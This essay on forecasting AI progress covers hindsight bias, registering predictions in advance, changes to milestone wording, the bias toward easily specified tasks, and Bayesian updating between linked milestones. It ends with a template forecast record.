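Updating correctly requires knowing what you believed before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recorded political experts' forecasts and later asked the experts to recall them. Many claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, according to Collins's notes on Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. This *hindsight bias* makes people learn too little, because someone who gave an event 20% but remembers giving it 60% sees little reason to change their beliefs.

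Tetlock also found that experts who were surprised revised their beliefs less than their own stated odds required. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, made 59% of the required change, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, made 19%. In some exercises the hedgehogs revised in the wrong direction. If the forecast date for the sink should move 1.8 years earlier, foxes would move it about 1.1 years and hedgehogs about 0.3 years.

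The remedy is to write the forecast down so that it can be checked later. Cotra had the impression that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated AI's usefulness in the real world, but she wrote in a January 2026 post that she couldn't check because she hadn't registered clear predictions. She did register predictions for 2025, and they were wrong in the opposite direction, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

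A written forecast helps less if its author changes the milestone afterwards. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. By August she was using a different milestone, "parity", the point when the company would be better off firing those people than giving up its AI agents. Planned Obsolescence discloses the change in a footnote and says she expects the two at similar times. But they needn't coincide, because a company might value its agents more than its staff and still slow down badly without the staff.

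Redwood Research handled a similar change better by giving a number for each version. Its writer forecast a 30% chance of a version of parity by the end of 2028, and about 26% for the stricter standard, under which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. Readers can see that the new wording accounts for about four points. Anyone who finds that a milestone was badly worded can likewise score the old wording as it stands and add the new one as a separate forecast.

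### Easy milestones and loose theories

Forecasters prefer milestones they can state precisely, and AI is unusually good at tasks that can be stated precisely. The milestones on a list can therefore arrive early even if AI is no better than expected at other work. Cotra thinks this happened with her list for 2026, because she chose the tasks partly for being easy to specify.

Redwood Research's figures suggest how large the effect could be. Besides the factor of 20 between easily checked software tasks and METR's, the writer thought AI's time horizon was two or three times shorter again on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. That makes a factor of 40 to 60 between the tasks that produce the most impressive demonstrations and the ordinary work of the same industry. (Naam's later comparison of benchmarks with company work, which used a higher success rate, found a much larger gap for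 that last step.)

A forecaster can limit this problem by drawing some tasks at random from a list that someone else made, and by having people judge the results that no program can. If AI manages only the easily specified tasks earlier than forecast, the forecaster has reason to move up the dates for other easily specified tasks, but much less reason to move up the dates for management or research judgement.

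Precise milestones also can't test a theory that permits every result. Yudkowsky's essay gives an extreme example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in a prisoner as further proof. An observation that is equally likely whether or not a theory is true can't be evidence for that theory.

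In the 2021 debate about general intelligence, Ngo struggled to find a test on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets in advance, stake their reputations on them, and keep scorecards that make it embarrassing not to honour the bets.

For example, a defender of the threshold view might give an 80% chance that B arrives within two years of A, while someone who thinks training data and feedback set the order might give 30%. By stating these forecasts, both accept that some result would count against their view. If B arrives in time, the odds move towards the threshold view by a factor of 80/30, or about 2.7. If it doesn't, they move towards the other view by a factor of 70/20, or 3.5.

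### Cotra's restraint about extreme outcomes

Besides the 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research, Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included a 5% chance of AI that beats the world's best expert in every domain, a 2.5% chance of AI that could survive and multiply without people, and a 0.5% chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI.

Her ordinary forecasts soon looked too cautious. In January, her median forecast for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. In a follow-up in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. But she didn't raise the 10%. Other forecasters had told her it was a bit high, and she wrote that it now felt "in the right ballpark again".

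By August she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, games were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. She still saw no need to raise the extreme probabilities "mechanically", because the tasks were easy to specify, which favoured AI, and because people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

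The point about specification is good because it implies a low correlation between her milestones and the extreme outcomes. The point about her colleagues is weaker. Their doubts were a reason to start below 10%, and by her own account the software results had brought her back to 10% by early March. She can't use the same doubts again to discount the summer's surprises in mathematics.

The two-ability model gives another reason for restraint, because it shows that moderately fast progress can be evidence against an extremely early arrival. Suppose B has a 5% chance of arriving by some very early deadline, and then A arrives two years early. If $r$ is 0.2, the chance that B meets the deadline rises to about 6%, but if $r$ is 0.9, it falls to 0.8%, even though B's expected date has moved 1.8 years earlier. With such a strong link, if B were going to arrive that early, A would probably have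 arrived much more than two years early.

The deadline matters too. If the 10% had been spread evenly between mid-January and the end of December, only about 4% would have been left by 13 August, so a forecaster who still gave 10% then would really have more than doubled the estimate. (The chance was probably higher late in the year, when AI would be more capable, so the true difference is smaller.)

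The argument against restraint is that forecasts should respond to unexpectedly fast progress. Redwood Research nearly doubled one of its probabilities partly for this reason. The AI Futures Project (2026) also moved its dates within three months. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had expected AI companies to value AI above all their human software engineers by late 2029, but changed this to mid-2028, partly because of newly tested models and partly because METR had changed its measure. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. If it does, early progress in software could itself cause an extreme outcome, and the calculation that gave 0.8% would no longer apply.

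Much of this disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different periods. Cotra's ran to the end of 2026, while Redwood Research's ran to the end of 2028. A forecaster can, without contradiction, move the expected date of automated AI research a year or more earlier and keep the probability that it arrives within months about the same. It would be much harder to defend leaving the probabilities for later dates unchanged as well.

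### A record to write in advance

A forecaster can settle most of these matters in half a page before any results arrive. The example uses the invented dates for the wedding and the sink. If the forecaster's views change, they write a new record and leave the old one unchanged.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone A | An agent arranges a wedding for at least fifty guests while people only approve payments, in at least five of ten documented attempts |
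| Milestone B | A robot stops a leak under the sink of an unfamiliar house within two hours and without remote control, in at least five of ten documented attempts |
| Judge | A named person with no forecast of their own, who applies this wording even if it later looks badly chosen |
| Dates | A in 2028 and B in 2030, each with a standard deviation of 3 years |
| Correlation | 50% on 0.9 and 50% on 0.2 |
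| If A arrives in 2027 | Bring B forward by about half a year |
| If B follows A by one to three years | Raise the probability of 0.9 to 72% |
| If B hasn't arrived four years after A | Raise the probability of 0.2 to 81% |
| How the forecaster chose the pair | Both are easy to specify, so an early arrival is weak evidence about tasks that aren't |
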